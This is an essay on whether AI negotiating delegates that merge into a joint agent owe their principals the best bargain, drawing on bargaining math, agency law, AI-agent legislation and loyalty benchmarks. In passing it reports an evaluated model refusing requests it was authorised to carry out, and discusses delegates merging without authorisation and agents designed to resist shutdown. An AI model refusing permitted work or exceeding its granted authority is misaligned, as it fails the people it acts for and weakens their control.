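# Can an AI agent merger that benefits every principal still breach the duty to get the best bargain?

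## AI delegates, mergers and the surplus a merger creates

In an AI agent merger, one joint agent replaces two or more AI agents that each act for a different person, and it serves all of those people. The idea goes back at least to 2008, when people discussed it as a way for powerful AI systems to cooperate without fighting or cheating. When the merging agents act for human beings, the merger also raises the question, familiar from the law and ethics of representation, of what an agent owes the person it acts for while it settles the terms.

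Suppose Ana and Ben own neighboring farms, and each has an AI agent with full authority to buy, sell and sign contracts. The two agents find that one joint agent could run both farms far better than they can separately. They agree to merge on terms that give Ana a small gain and Ben a large one. Ben would still have had good reason to accept if Ana's agent had held out for more. On one view, Ana has no complaint of disloyalty, since the merger leaves her better off. On the opposing view, making her better off was not enough, because her agent let Ben have part of the joint gain that was hers to claim.

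### Delegates

Economists and lawyers both call the person an agent acts for the "principal". A delegate is an AI agent that acts and bargains for one principal. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI assistance in multi-party negotiations, distinguishes delegates, which take over the decision entirely, from advisors and coaches.

Simple AI delegates already exist. In *Project Deal* (2026), an Anthropic experiment, agents running on the company's Claude models traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to their principals for approval. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, expects such agents to become people's "faithful representatives", negotiating and checking agreements for them at very low cost. Obadia pictures a world of many agents, each holding its own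 principal's private information, as the alternative to a single all-powerful AI.

Other writers want delegates for protection. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* recommends them as a partial remedy for the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over what people now do. But it warns that companies and states will have representatives too, probably running on far more computing power, and that an ordinary person's representative would probably lose to them. This can happen even in a deal that benefits everyone, since a weak delegate may bring its principal a real gain while the stronger side keeps nearly all the rest of the surplus.

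*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) puts the relation between delegate and principal into a formula. Write *U* for the delegate's objective and *W* for its principal's welfare, both defined over the same outcomes. The divergence is then

*D* = *U* − *W*,

and it represents the welfare that a principal stands to lose by acting through someone else. Much research on AI alignment tries to make *D* small. The dispute about mergers would remain even if *D* were zero. A delegate that wanted exactly what is good for Ana would prefer more for her to less, but it would still have to decide how hard to press and when to stop, and anyone judging its conduct would need a standard that separates a breach of loyalty from a disappointing result.

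### How two delegates could merge

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, compared two ways for companies to cooperate: trading and merging. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and each misses opportunities because it does not know what the other knows. A merger avoids some of these problems but creates others, since the owners of the larger firm must keep watching managers who have aims of their own. Dai argued that two AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing over all their information and physical assets to it. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is for the party concerned.

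The two delegates would first bargain over the design of the joint agent, including how much weight it gives each principal's interests. They would build it at a site both can monitor, so that each can confirm it runs the agreed design. They would then transfer money, data and equipment to it in stages, to limit what either side could take by breaking off halfway. Finally, both delegates would shut down.

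This procedure is attractive because it helps the delegates commit to a deal. If they only sign a contract, they must keep checking each other for as long as it runs, and each must worry that the other will find a loophole. If they merge, they need to verify only once, while they build the joint agent, that it will pursue the agreed mixture of goals. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. Once the original delegates have shut down, neither can go back on the deal. Dai conjectured that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one to get these gains, which is the opposite of the many-agent world that Obadia describes.

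This account is idealized. The skeptical post *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* points out that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, and compares reading another AI's source code to reading another person's MRI scan. The objection is strong for delegates built from trained neural networks, because they would have to estimate what their principals value, and a merger would combine those estimates, errors included. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* also suggests that an AI that allows a human to shut it down or alter it seemingly cannot merge with one that doesn't, or that does so on different terms. Ana and Ben would therefore have to agree on who may switch off the joint agent, as well as on what it should pursue.

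Even when a merger works perfectly and ensures that the parties keep their agreement, they still have to decide which agreement to make.

### Value handshakes

One proposal that does address the terms is the value handshake, a merger in which the joint agent takes over both sides' goals in proportion to their strength. The usual example comes from a blog post that the writer Scott Alexander published on an April 1. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* notes that the date left him some plausible deniability. In the example, humans have built an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, and aliens have built one whose goal is to fill it with thumbtacks. Both AIs can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they merge into a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60/40 mix.

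Both sides keep what a war would have destroyed, and neither risks winning so narrowly that a third party can then defeat it. The handshake is also better than a treaty that splits the universe into two territories. If some materials make better paperclips and others better thumbtacks, a joint agent can use each material for what it suits best without trading across a border.

The phrase "60/40 mix" is ambiguous, however. It could mean that the joint agent turns 60 percent of everything into paperclips, or that it gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 when it values outcomes. Suppose that every unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and that each AI values every additional unit of its product equally. An agent that maximizes 0.6 times the paperclips plus 0.4 times the thumbtacks will then make only paperclips, because each paperclip adds 0.6 to the total and each thumbtack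 adds only 0.4. The thumbtack AI gets nothing from the merger, although it would have had a 40 percent chance of winning everything in a war. So weights equal to the odds of victory do not even guarantee that both sides gain. Whether they do depends on what the joint agent can achieve for each side, and how much the other side loses as a result.

The handshake also sets the weights by power alone. That may suit two AIs that pursue their own goals and answer to nobody, but Ana's delegate acts for her. If it accepts a low weight for her because Ben's delegate is stronger, she can ask whether it did its job.

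### The surplus in numbers

To see what Ana might complain of, it helps to put figures on the case. Let *a* be Ana's utility and *b* Ben's. If the delegates reach no agreement, Ana gets 20 and Ben gets 40. This pair, (20, 40), is the disagreement point. A merger can achieve any pair on the curve

*a*² + *b*² = 10,000,

where both numbers are positive. The curve is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which neither principal can gain unless the other loses. Its bend reflects diminishing returns: the more the joint agent already does for Ana, the more each further unit for her costs Ben.

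The merger in the story leads to (28, 96). This point lies on the frontier, since 28² + 96² = 10,000, so the joint agent wastes nothing. It is also a Pareto improvement on having no agreement, because it leaves both principals better off. But a merger that leads to (60, 80) also lies on the frontier and benefits both. The surplus is the gain from an agreement over the disagreement point, and the two mergers divide it very differently.

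| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Ana's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 40 | – | – | – |
| Merger at (28, 96) | 28 | 96 | 8 | 56 | 0.23 |
| Merger at (60, 80) | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.43 |

The last column follows from a result that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, studied a single agent that makes decisions for several principals, and proved a version of it. A policy for such an agent is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better for one principal without doing worse for another, if and only if it maximizes

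*w*₁ × (expected utility of principal 1) + *w*₂ × (expected utility of principal 2)

for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that are not negative and add up to one. (Strictly, a weight of exactly zero can let in wasteful policies, because the agent then has no reason to help that principal even when help is free. The case does not arise here.)

The proof is geometric. The agent can choose between policies at random, so if it can reach two pairs of expected utilities, it can also reach every pair on the straight line between them. The reachable pairs therefore form a region without dents. At any point on the region's outer edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. The weights stay fixed only if the principals hold the same beliefs about the world; Critch and Russell showed that otherwise an efficient joint agent must shift its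 weights over time.

For Ana and Ben the weights are easy to work out. Let Ana's weight be *w* and Ben's 1 − *w*. The joint agent picks the point on the curve where *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* is largest. At that point a small step along the curve must leave the sum unchanged. A step that gives Ana one small unit costs Ben *a*/*b* units, so the step leaves the sum unchanged when *w* = (1 − *w*) × *a*/*b*. Rearranged, this gives

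*w* / (1 − *w*) = *a* / *b*, or *w* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The weights are proportional to the coordinates of the point they select. For (28, 96), Ana's weight is 28/124, or about 0.23. For (60, 80), it is 60/140, or about 0.43.

The ratio of the weights is thus the rate at which the deal trades Ben's utility for Ana's. At (28, 96), one more unit for Ana would take only about 0.29 units from Ben, and at (60, 80) it would take 0.75. Ana's delegate could therefore have gained more for her than Ben would have lost, since moving from (28, 96) to (60, 80) adds 32 to Ana's utility and takes 16 from Ben's.

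After the merger it is too late to ask for that move. A joint agent with a weight of 0.23 for Ana scores (28, 96) at about 80.6 and (60, 80) at about 75.5, so it would reject the move as a loss, as it was designed to do. If anyone failed Ana, it was her own delegate, by agreeing to that weight.

A weight has meaning only relative to the scales on which the parties measure utility. Doubling all of Ana's utility numbers would not change the merger at (28, 96) itself, but it would lower her weight in it to about 0.13. A weight below one half therefore doesn't prove that a bargain is bad. Requiring a gain for both sides also doesn't narrow the choice very much, because every point on the curve that gives Ana more than 20 and Ben more than 40 is a Pareto improvement, and Ana's weights at those points run from about 0.17 to about 0.70.

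### Two views of loyalty, and three duties

On the sufficiency view, a merger satisfies loyalty if it leaves each principal better off than at the disagreement point. Any merger that gives Ana a weight between 0.17 and 0.70 passes this test. On the share view, a loyal delegate must also secure its principal's share of the surplus. The merger at (28, 96) may well fail that test, depending on what "share" means.

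Designers of tests for AI negotiators have already had to choose between these views, though they do not use these names. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) derives automatic checks from the duties of agents in American law. Under these checks, an AI agent breaches loyalty only if it binds its principal to terms worse than the principal's reservation value, the worst terms the principal would accept rather than have no deal. Liu reports the surplus separately, so an agent that settles exactly at the reservation value and gains nothing for its principal still counts as loyal. This is the sufficiency view with a lower threshold. If Ana would accept anything above 20, her delegate comfortably passes Liu's loyalty check at (28, 96).

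Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, by contrast, scores results from 0, for the acceptable outcome that most favors the counterparty, to 1, for the one that most favors the principal. The best Ana could get without pushing Ben below 40 is about 91.7. On this scale (28, 96) scores about 0.11 and (60, 80) about 0.56, although Liu's loyalty check would treat them alike. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) is closer to Microsoft's position than to Liu's, since it counts giving way to pressure on the principal's stated positions as a failure of loyalty. It protects stated positions, however, so a principal who never named a figure would get little help from it.

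The share view itself covers at least three different duties.

A largest-share duty requires a delegate to get the most that the other side could be persuaded to concede. If Ben would accept anything above 40, Ana's delegate must push toward 91.7 for her, so both (60, 80) and (28, 96) breach the duty. Microsoft's measure of results applies a similar standard, since it gives full marks only for the extreme outcome.

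A fair-share duty requires the share that a stated bargaining solution assigns. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division from the frontier, given the disagreement point. Economists have proposed several such rules, which sometimes pick different divisions. For example, a rule of equal gains selects (60, 80), where Ana and Ben each gain 40. Under that rule, Ana's delegate must refuse to settle for 28 but has no duty to press for 91.7.

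A duty of diligence requires a delegate to do what a competent agent would do to improve the terms, whatever the result. Microsoft scores diligence separately, by comparing each of the agent's actions with what a reasonable agent would have done in the same position, because an agent that accepts the first offer may still get a good price by luck. Liu also separates diligence from loyalty, and checks whether the agent pursues the remedies open to it when the other side refuses to change its position.

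An argument against one of these duties may not apply to the others. For instance, two delegates cannot both get the largest share, because Ana's best outcome leaves Ben with 40, and Ben's best, about 98, leaves Ana with 20. That is a problem for a largest-share duty, but two delegates that accept the same fair-share rule can both comply with it by agreeing to a single outcome. Disagreement over which division is fair is a problem for the fair-share duty, but it matters little for a duty of diligence. Ana's delegate breaches the diligence duty if it accepts (28, 96) without making a counteroffer. But if it argues her case well and Ben's delegate will not move, it can still end up at (28, 96) and have fulfilled the duty.

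## The argument that a gain for every principal satisfies loyalty

People usually call an agent disloyal when it sells out its principal, for example by taking a bribe, passing secrets to the other side, or steering business to a friend. An agent that secures a modest gain for its principal has done none of these things. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) draws a similar distinction in American agency law between disloyalty, which betrays the principal's interests, and an ordinary breach of contract, which may only disappoint. Ana got 28 when she might have got 60, which looks more like disappointment than betrayal.

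That thought is the core of the sufficiency view. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Loyalty forbids an agent to betray its principal, and asks for nothing beyond that.
2. An agent that accepts terms above its principal's reservation value, and gains nothing by doing so, betrays no one.
3. A person whom a deal leaves better off has no complaint about it.
4. So a merger that leaves every principal better off, arranged by delegates that gain nothing from it, satisfies loyalty to each of them.

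The first two premises are enough for the conclusion. The third answers the objection that loyalty requires more than the absence of betrayal. If a person who gains never has a complaint, an agent that ignored the extra requirement would wrong nobody, and the requirement would seem empty.

### Why the agent must gain nothing

The words "gains nothing by doing so" are an important part of the second premise. The bare sufficiency view considers only whether each principal comes out ahead, but agency law has long condemned some agents whose principals did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, forbids an agent to acquire a material benefit from a third party in connection with a transaction for the principal, with no exception for cases where the principal profits. If Ben had paid the company that runs Ana's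 delegate to settle at (28, 96), the delegate would have been disloyal even though Ana would still be 8 units better off than with no deal.

One of DeMott's cases illustrates how easily an agent can breach the duty of loyalty in a deal that benefits the principal. The travel company Priceline invited customers to bid for hotel rooms. It accepted a bid only when it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. Every successful bidder got a room at a price they had offered to pay, so the deal was acceptable by the customer's own standard. Customers nevertheless sued, arguing that Priceline was their travel agent and had no right to the difference. The dispute was about whether Priceline was their agent. DeMott notes that an agent who takes such a benefit without the principal's consent commits a "garden-variety" breach.

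An AI delegate has no bank account or career, so almost any AI delegate would pass a loyalty test that looked only for a gain to the delegate. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on how badly AI systems fit the law of agency, points out that such systems can act disloyally without any self-interest, through technical failure or because their design serves the provider. The test therefore also has to cover gains to the company that built or runs the delegate.

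It also has to cover Ben, because in a negotiation over a surplus, whatever Ana's delegate gives up goes to the other side. If the delegate conceded because it wanted Ben to do well, it used Ana's authority for someone else's ends, and most people would call that betrayal even though it took no bribe. So the second premise is plausible only for a delegate that acts solely for its principal but settles for less than it could have got, through haste, timidity or error. Whether such a delegate is loyal depends on how much loyalty requires.

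### Does loyalty only prohibit?

Lawyers have argued for decades over almost exactly this point. A fiduciary is a person who has to put someone else's interests first, such as a trustee, company director, solicitor or agent. They all agree that a fiduciary must not enter into a conflict of interest or make an unauthorized profit, but they disagree about whether loyalty consists only of such prohibitions or also requires the fiduciary to do something.

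The prohibitive reading is found mainly in Australian law. In the High Court of Australia's *Breen v Williams* (1996), a patient claimed a right to see her doctor's records about her, partly on the ground that the doctor was a fiduciary. Two of the judges wrote that Australian law imposes the two prohibitions on fiduciaries but no general positive duty to act in the other person's interests. The court later adopted this position more firmly. *Equitable obligations and the point at which they become fiduciary* (Owens, 2026), a paper by an Australian judge, treats it as uncontroversial in Australia that a fiduciary has no positive fiduciary obligation to act in another's best interest.

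Defenders of this view do not mean to excuse neglect. They argue that a fiduciary has usually taken on a job, for example under a contract or a trust deed, and that the law of contract or negligence deals with failure to do it. On their account, the prohibitions keep fiduciaries away from temptations that could interfere with the job. Matthew Conaglen's *Fiduciary Loyalty* (2010) turned this idea into a general theory that the rules on conflicts and profits exist to make fiduciaries more likely to perform their other duties properly.

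Conaglen's theory gives the sufficiency view its best legal support, since a delegate with no conflict and no secret profit has done everything loyalty requires. But if loyalty exists to protect the performance of other duties, a delegate can be loyal and still fail to perform them. If Ana's delegate undertook to bargain for her as well as it could, its freedom from conflicts would be a reason to expect good bargaining but would not fulfil that undertaking.

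The American formulation is broader. Section 8.01 of the *Restatement* requires an agent "to act loyally for the principal's benefit" in all matters connected with the relationship. The sections that follow contain specific prohibitions on profits, acting for an adverse party, competing, and misusing property or information, but the general principle is a positive duty.

Lionel Smith, in *Prescriptive Fiduciary Duties* (2018), argues against the prohibitive reading. Prohibitions never require anyone to act, so a trustee or director who ignored the role they agreed to fill would have no conflict, make no profit, and therefore count as perfectly loyal. Smith finds this unacceptable. He also argues that the prohibitive reading goes back only to the 1980s and fits poorly with settled law. Fiduciaries have long had strict duties to disclose information, and the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom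 has held that if trustees or directors use their powers for an improper purpose, the court can set the act aside, even if nobody had a conflict or made a profit.

Some Australian judges agree with him. In the litigation over the collapsed Bell Group, the Western Australian Court of Appeal held that directors' duties to act in good faith for their company are fiduciary, even though they may require positive action. The High Court was due to hear an appeal in September 2013, but the parties settled a few weeks before. Owens reports that in *Naaman v Jaken Properties*, a recent case about trustees, a majority of the High Court found it unnecessary to decide whether the fiduciary label is useful beyond the prohibitions.

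Smith's idle fiduciary is a good objection to the claim that loyalty requires only the absence of betrayal. Suppose Ana's delegate had never answered Ben's messages. It would have betrayed no one in the narrow sense, yet few people would call it a loyal representative. A defender of the premise can reply that the silent delegate was negligent or in breach of contract, but not disloyal. Smith concedes that the two camps mostly agree about what a fiduciary has to do, and disagree about which of those duties to call "fiduciary". But that defense reduces the sufficiency view to a claim about which word to use, since both camps would say that the silent delegate failed Ana.

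The active reading also does not entitle Ana to a particular share. A duty to act for her benefit concerns the purpose for which the delegate uses its power to settle. A delegate that honestly tries to do well for her and ends at (28, 96) has acted for her benefit, and section 8.01 does not require it to get her 60.

### Loyalty and competence

In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), the English Court of Appeal distinguished disloyalty from incompetence. A solicitor acted for both a couple buying a house and the building society that was to lend them money. The solicitor admitted negligently failing to tell the lender certain facts. The Estates Gazette reported that the High Court had found a breach of trust as well as negligence and breach of contract, but the Court of Appeal held that the lender had not established the breach of trust. Lord Justice Millett explained that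 a breach of fiduciary obligation involves disloyalty or infidelity, and that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" is not unfaithful.

American law keeps the two duties in separate sections. Section 8.08 of the *Restatement* requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special skills has to meet a higher standard, which could be demanding for AI delegates. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that companies claim advanced competence when they market their systems as able to handle complex tasks, and fall short of it when the systems misread instructions or invent facts. By the same reasoning, a delegate sold as an expert negotiator could be careless in accepting terms that nobody would blame a farmer's cousin for accepting.

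So it matters how Ana's delegate came to agree to (28, 96). The table shows how the different duties would probably apply.

| What the delegate did | Loyalty as prohibition | Loyalty as active duty | Care and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let its provider take a secret payment from Ben | Breach | Breach | Depends on its efforts |
| Gave way because it wanted to favor Ben | Breach | Breach | Depends on its efforts |
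| Accepted Ben's first offer without trying for more | No breach | Probable breach | Probable breach |
| Tried honestly, but bargained badly | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Bargained well, but Ben would not move | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Ana gets the same result in every row, and it leaves her better off than no agreement. The two readings of loyalty differ only over the delegate that accepted the first offer without trying for a better one. Under either reading, that delegate and the one that tried but bargained badly would probably both have breached the duty of care.

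Calling a duty fiduciary still has practical effects. Smith lists remedies that may be available for a breach of fiduciary duty, including orders to undo the transaction and hand over profits. Outsiders who took part in the breach can also be liable. For Ana, the chance to undo the merger might be worth more than damages. Courts differ, however, on which duties they call fiduciary. American courts normally include the duty of care, and Smith notes that when the House of Lords later relied on *Mothew*, it held only that carelessness does not breach the fiduciary duty *of loyalty*. In some countries, therefore, a loyal but careless agent can still breach a fiduciary duty.

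Mere incompetence, then, is not disloyalty, and to that extent the sufficiency view is right. But loyalty is a defence only against an accusation of betrayal, and a loyal delegate still has to explain to a client why it never made a counteroffer.

### What proposals for AI agents require

None of these duties applies directly to software. The law treats an AI agent as its user's tool, and a program has no assets to pay compensation. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), therefore uses agency law as a model for new legislation. The legislation would put a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with fields such as health care and finance.

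They define the duty as acting in users' best interests within the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. "Best interests" could in principle include getting good terms, but none of the four obligations they derive from the duty covers that. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions, and keep the agent from steering users toward the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

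The brief's example is a travel agent that books an affiliate's expensive hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. The user pays too much, but the agent is at fault because of the affiliation. If it had booked the same room through lack of effort, with no affiliate involved, it would not clearly have broken any of the four obligations.

The main bill in the US Congress is similar, with one important addition. In June 2026 the office of Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which would give people a right to use AI agents of their choice on large online platforms. Warner's office promises in a summary that agents will "act with a duty of loyalty to their user", but the draft's list of duties does not use the word "loyalty". It forbids an agent to manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes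 reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

Ana's delegate gained nothing at (28, 96). Whether it harmed her depends on what her 28 is compared with. Her best argument under these clauses would be that people who appoint an agent to bargain reasonably expect it to bargain. But the draft separately requires the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, and a lazy settlement would fit most easily under that requirement. The draft thus treats conflicts and harm separately from effort, much as *Mothew* and the *Restatement* do.

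The bill also has a rule that could apply to a merger regardless of its terms. An agent may not transfer its authority to an AI system operated by another entity unless the user has given express, specific and revocable authorization, and the recipient must then owe the user the same duties. So if another entity ran the joint agent, Ana's delegate would break the rule by merging without her authorization, even if it got her an excellent bargain. The farm case would probably fall outside the bill, which covers dealings on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. But the rule shows that legislators can care about who acts for a person as well as how that person fares.

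Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on July 21, 2026, as S. 5051, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that it was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The firm's summary of the duties matches the June draft on self-dealing, foreseeable harm, users' expectations and diligence. The firm also notes that the bill leaves open when an AI agent can legally bind its user. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

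Engineers who turn loyalty into software tests have taken the same approach. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), written for a Stanford project on loyal agents, defines loyalty in practice as making no recommendation influenced by a vendor's payment without disclosing that influence. It treats a failure to show the diligence of a competent peer as a breach of care. Greenwood told GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, what its duties were and tested it on 47 scenarios. The model passed the check for conflicts of interest in all three scenarios where it applied, but three are too few to show much.

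Another language model judged whether each of the tested model's responses met the spirit of the duties, and passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios. In a typical failure, the tested model refused requests it had authority to carry out, citing unwarranted worries about authorization. This is a mild case of Smith's fiduciary behind drawn blinds, since an agent that declines to act will rarely have a conflict of interest or be of much use.

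None of these proposals argues that a poor bargain is good enough, so they should not be counted as support for the sufficiency view. They mostly leave poor bargains to the duty of care, or do not discuss them. The proposals focus on companies that steer users for commercial gain, which already happens and is easier to police than a poor bargain. An investigator can look for a commission in a company's accounts, but to show that Ana could have had another 32 units, the investigator would need to know what Ben would have accepted.

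### Can someone who gains have a complaint?

The remaining premise is that a person has no complaint if a deal leaves them better off. If that were true, the legal distinctions would matter less, because Ana could have no real grievance on any legal ground.

A gain for every principal does not always satisfy loyalty. Suppose an executor gives an heir half of what a will left her and hands the rest to her brother. She is richer than before, but she has an obvious complaint because the other half was hers. A defender of the argument will answer that the surplus from a merger is different because it does not exist until the parties agree, so nobody owned it beforehand. Moral philosophers writing about exploitation have long debated whether someone can complain about receiving a small part of a gain that belonged to no one.

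Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) made the central problem familiar. Many deals that look exploitative benefit both sides and are agreed to by both, although we tend to think of exploiters as harming their victims. Wertheimer's cases include commercial surrogacy, college athletes who earn their universities large sums, and contracts that courts refuse to enforce because the terms are so one-sided. In a simple case of the same type, a driver is stuck in snow on an empty road. She is in no danger, but would pay up to $1,000 to avoid a miserable night in the car. The usual charge for a tow is $100, but the owner of a passing tow truck asks for $900. She accepts, and is better off by the equivalent of $100. Many people still think the owner has treated her wrongly. Wertheimer suggested that a fair price in such cases is roughly what a competitive market would produce, which here would be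 about $100.

Suppose the owner could have driven past without doing anything wrong. The driver would then have spent the night in the car. The $900 deal was better for both of them and bad for nobody else. It is hard to see how the deal could be wrong when everyone involved prefers it to an alternative that would not have been wrong. Wertheimer called the underlying principle the non-worseness claim: if A may permissibly decline to deal with B, then a deal that benefits both, that B consents to, and that harms no one else cannot be morally worse than no deal.

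If the claim is true and as strong as its defenders say, Ben seems to have done nothing wrong. He had no duty to merge his farm with Ana's, and merging at (28, 96) left her better off than if he had refused.

One could resist the claim by denying that walking away is permissible. If the driver were freezing to death, the owner would have a duty to help, so driving past could not be the baseline. But this reply does not help in ordinary commercial cases, where people are free not to deal.

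Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) suggests a deeper reply. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both children with the same injury to yourself. Most people think that you may do nothing, because losing your arms is a great deal to ask. They also think that it would be wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other without further injury. But saving one is better for the children than saving none. So an act can be wrong even though it is better for the people it affects than a permissible alternative.

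Saving only one child is wrong because there is a third option, saving both. The sacrifice excuses someone who stays away, but someone who makes it anyway has no excuse for leaving a child behind. Horton concludes that if you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, you ought to save both. The non-worseness claim leaves out this kind of option because it compares a deal only with no deal.

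Applied to the farms, Horton's reasoning counts more strongly against Ana's delegate than against Ben. Ben would have to give up 16 units to move from (28, 96) to (60, 80). The person in Horton's case who has already lost both arms has no such sacrifice to point to, so Ben's case isn't really like Horton's. Ana's delegate gives up nothing of its own when it asks for more.

There is one difference. The rescuer can simply choose to save both children, whereas the delegate cannot choose (60, 80) without Ben's agreement, and asking for it may carry a risk for Ana. Suppose that Ben will either accept a demand for (60, 80) or break off the talks for good, leaving her with 20. If the chance that he breaks off is *p*, the demand gives her on average

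60 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 60 − 40*p*,

which is more than 28 as long as *p* is below 0.8. Ben would have to be very likely to walk out before a delegate that cares about her average result should take the 28 without asking. If his earlier offer stays open after he refuses, asking risks nothing at all.

### From the other party to one's own agent

Even if the non-worseness claim cleared Ben completely, it would not follow that it clears Ana's delegate. The argument about Ben relies on his having a "permissible alternative", which is not to deal at all, and the delegate is not free in that way. According to the *Restatement*, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. Having agreed, the delegate may not leave Ana at the disagreement point for no reason when a better result is available. It may refuse a particular offer,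 but only for reasons that concern her, such as a realistic hope of improving it.

Staying and bargaining halfheartedly can be worse than resigning, even if it gets Ana 28 instead of the 20 she gets without a deal. A defender of the argument could point out that the delegate was free to resign and leave her with 20. The *Restatement* does allow an agent to renounce its authority, whatever the two have agreed, though resigning may breach a contract. But an agent renounces its authority by telling the principal, and the renunciation takes effect when the principal has notice of it. Ana would then know that nobody was bargaining for her, and she could appoint another delegate or talk to Ben herself. An agent that stays and bargains halfheartedly takes those options away, because she has no reason to look for help elsewhere.

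Consent is also a problem for the argument, because the non-worseness claim covers deals that the weaker party accepts for herself, as the stranded driver does when she agrees to pay $900. Ana's delegate accepted for her, and she objects to that acceptance. She gave the delegate authority to merge, and that may bind her to Ben, but the delegate can't rely on it as consent to what would otherwise be a breach of loyalty. DeMott explains that such consent requires the principal to agree to a particular act or a definite type of act, after the agent has disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect her judgment.

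Ana would have no complaint if the delegate had told her that Ben would probably go as high as (60, 80) and she had replied that she would rather have 28 today than argue with a neighbor. Without that conversation, her silence is only weak evidence that she would have made that choice.

Finally, Ana objects that her delegate had a job to do for her and did not do it, which is not a complaint of exploitation. The tow truck's owner takes advantage of someone to whom the owner has promised nothing, while Ana's delegate took no advantage of her. Similarly, a doctor who was free to turn a patient away but accepted them cannot defend careless treatment by saying that the patient is healthier than if the doctor had refused.

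These arguments show that Ana's gain does not release her delegate from the job it took on. They do not establish how much the delegate had to win, or that it had to win anything beyond what a real effort would have produced. The size of the job depends on what Ana asked for. If she wants the farms merged by Friday and tells her delegate to take the first offer that beats 20, it does all she asked by accepting (28, 96), and the sufficiency view is correct for that delegate. DeMott describes an agent's duty as interpreting instructions faithfully, as it reasonably believes the principal would wish at the time it acts. If Ana says only that she would accept anything above 20, she has told her delegate when to walk away, without telling it to stop at 21.

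## Better off than what: the choice of comparison

Every figure so far for Ana's gain is measured from her 20 at the disagreement point. But "better off" needs a comparison, and people who use the phrase do not always mean better off than at the disagreement point. A merger that leaves Ana better off than she is today may leave her worse off than she would have been in a year without it, or with another partner. Anyone who holds the sufficiency view needs a reason for measuring from one of these points and ignoring the others.

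### Four comparisons

Four comparisons matter most for a merger:

- The principal's present position is what she has on the day her delegate signs.
- The outcome with no merger is what she would go on to have if the delegates reached no agreement. This is the disagreement point.
- The best rival merger available is the best result she could get by merging with other partners, on terms they would accept.
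- The result of a diligent agent is what a competent delegate would have obtained for her, given what it could learn at the time and what learning it would cost.

Moral philosophers use more than one of these comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes mutually beneficial exploitation as leaving both parties better off than before, a comparison with their present position. It also recounts John Locke's view that it would be unjust to charge a captain in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. Like Wertheimer in the tow truck case, Locke compared the price with the market price, which is roughly what rival sellers would have charged.

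Any two of the four comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In each row below, the merger gives Ana at least as much as three of the comparisons and less than the other.

| Case | Merger gives Ana | Present position | No merger | Best rival | Diligent agent | Merger falls short of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing well | 15 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 15 | Present position |
| Price rise | 28 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 28 | No merger |
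| Hidden rival | 28 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 | Best rival |
| Timid delegate | 28 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 50 | Diligent agent |

In the first case, Ana's well is running dry and her farm will soon be worth only 10 to her. No delegate could get her more than 15, so hers has done well, although she ends up with less than she has today. In the second, she signs on fixed terms, and then crop prices rise unexpectedly. She would have done better to stay out, but her delegate could not have known that. In the third, a distant landowner would have given her 40 but had told no one that a merger was of interest. In the fourth, Ben would have gone as high as 50 if her delegate had made a counteroffer.

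Comparing a principal's position after a merger with its present position is a poor way to judge its delegate. If the principal's prospects were already changing, it could end up worse off despite good work or better off despite bad work. A better test compares the merger with what the delegate could reasonably have expected, when it signed, to happen without one. A diligent delegate will not knowingly accept less than that, because it can always refuse to merge. Both views of loyalty can therefore treat the expected no-merger outcome as a minimum. They disagree about whether the delegate should also be judged against other possible mergers and what better work would have achieved.

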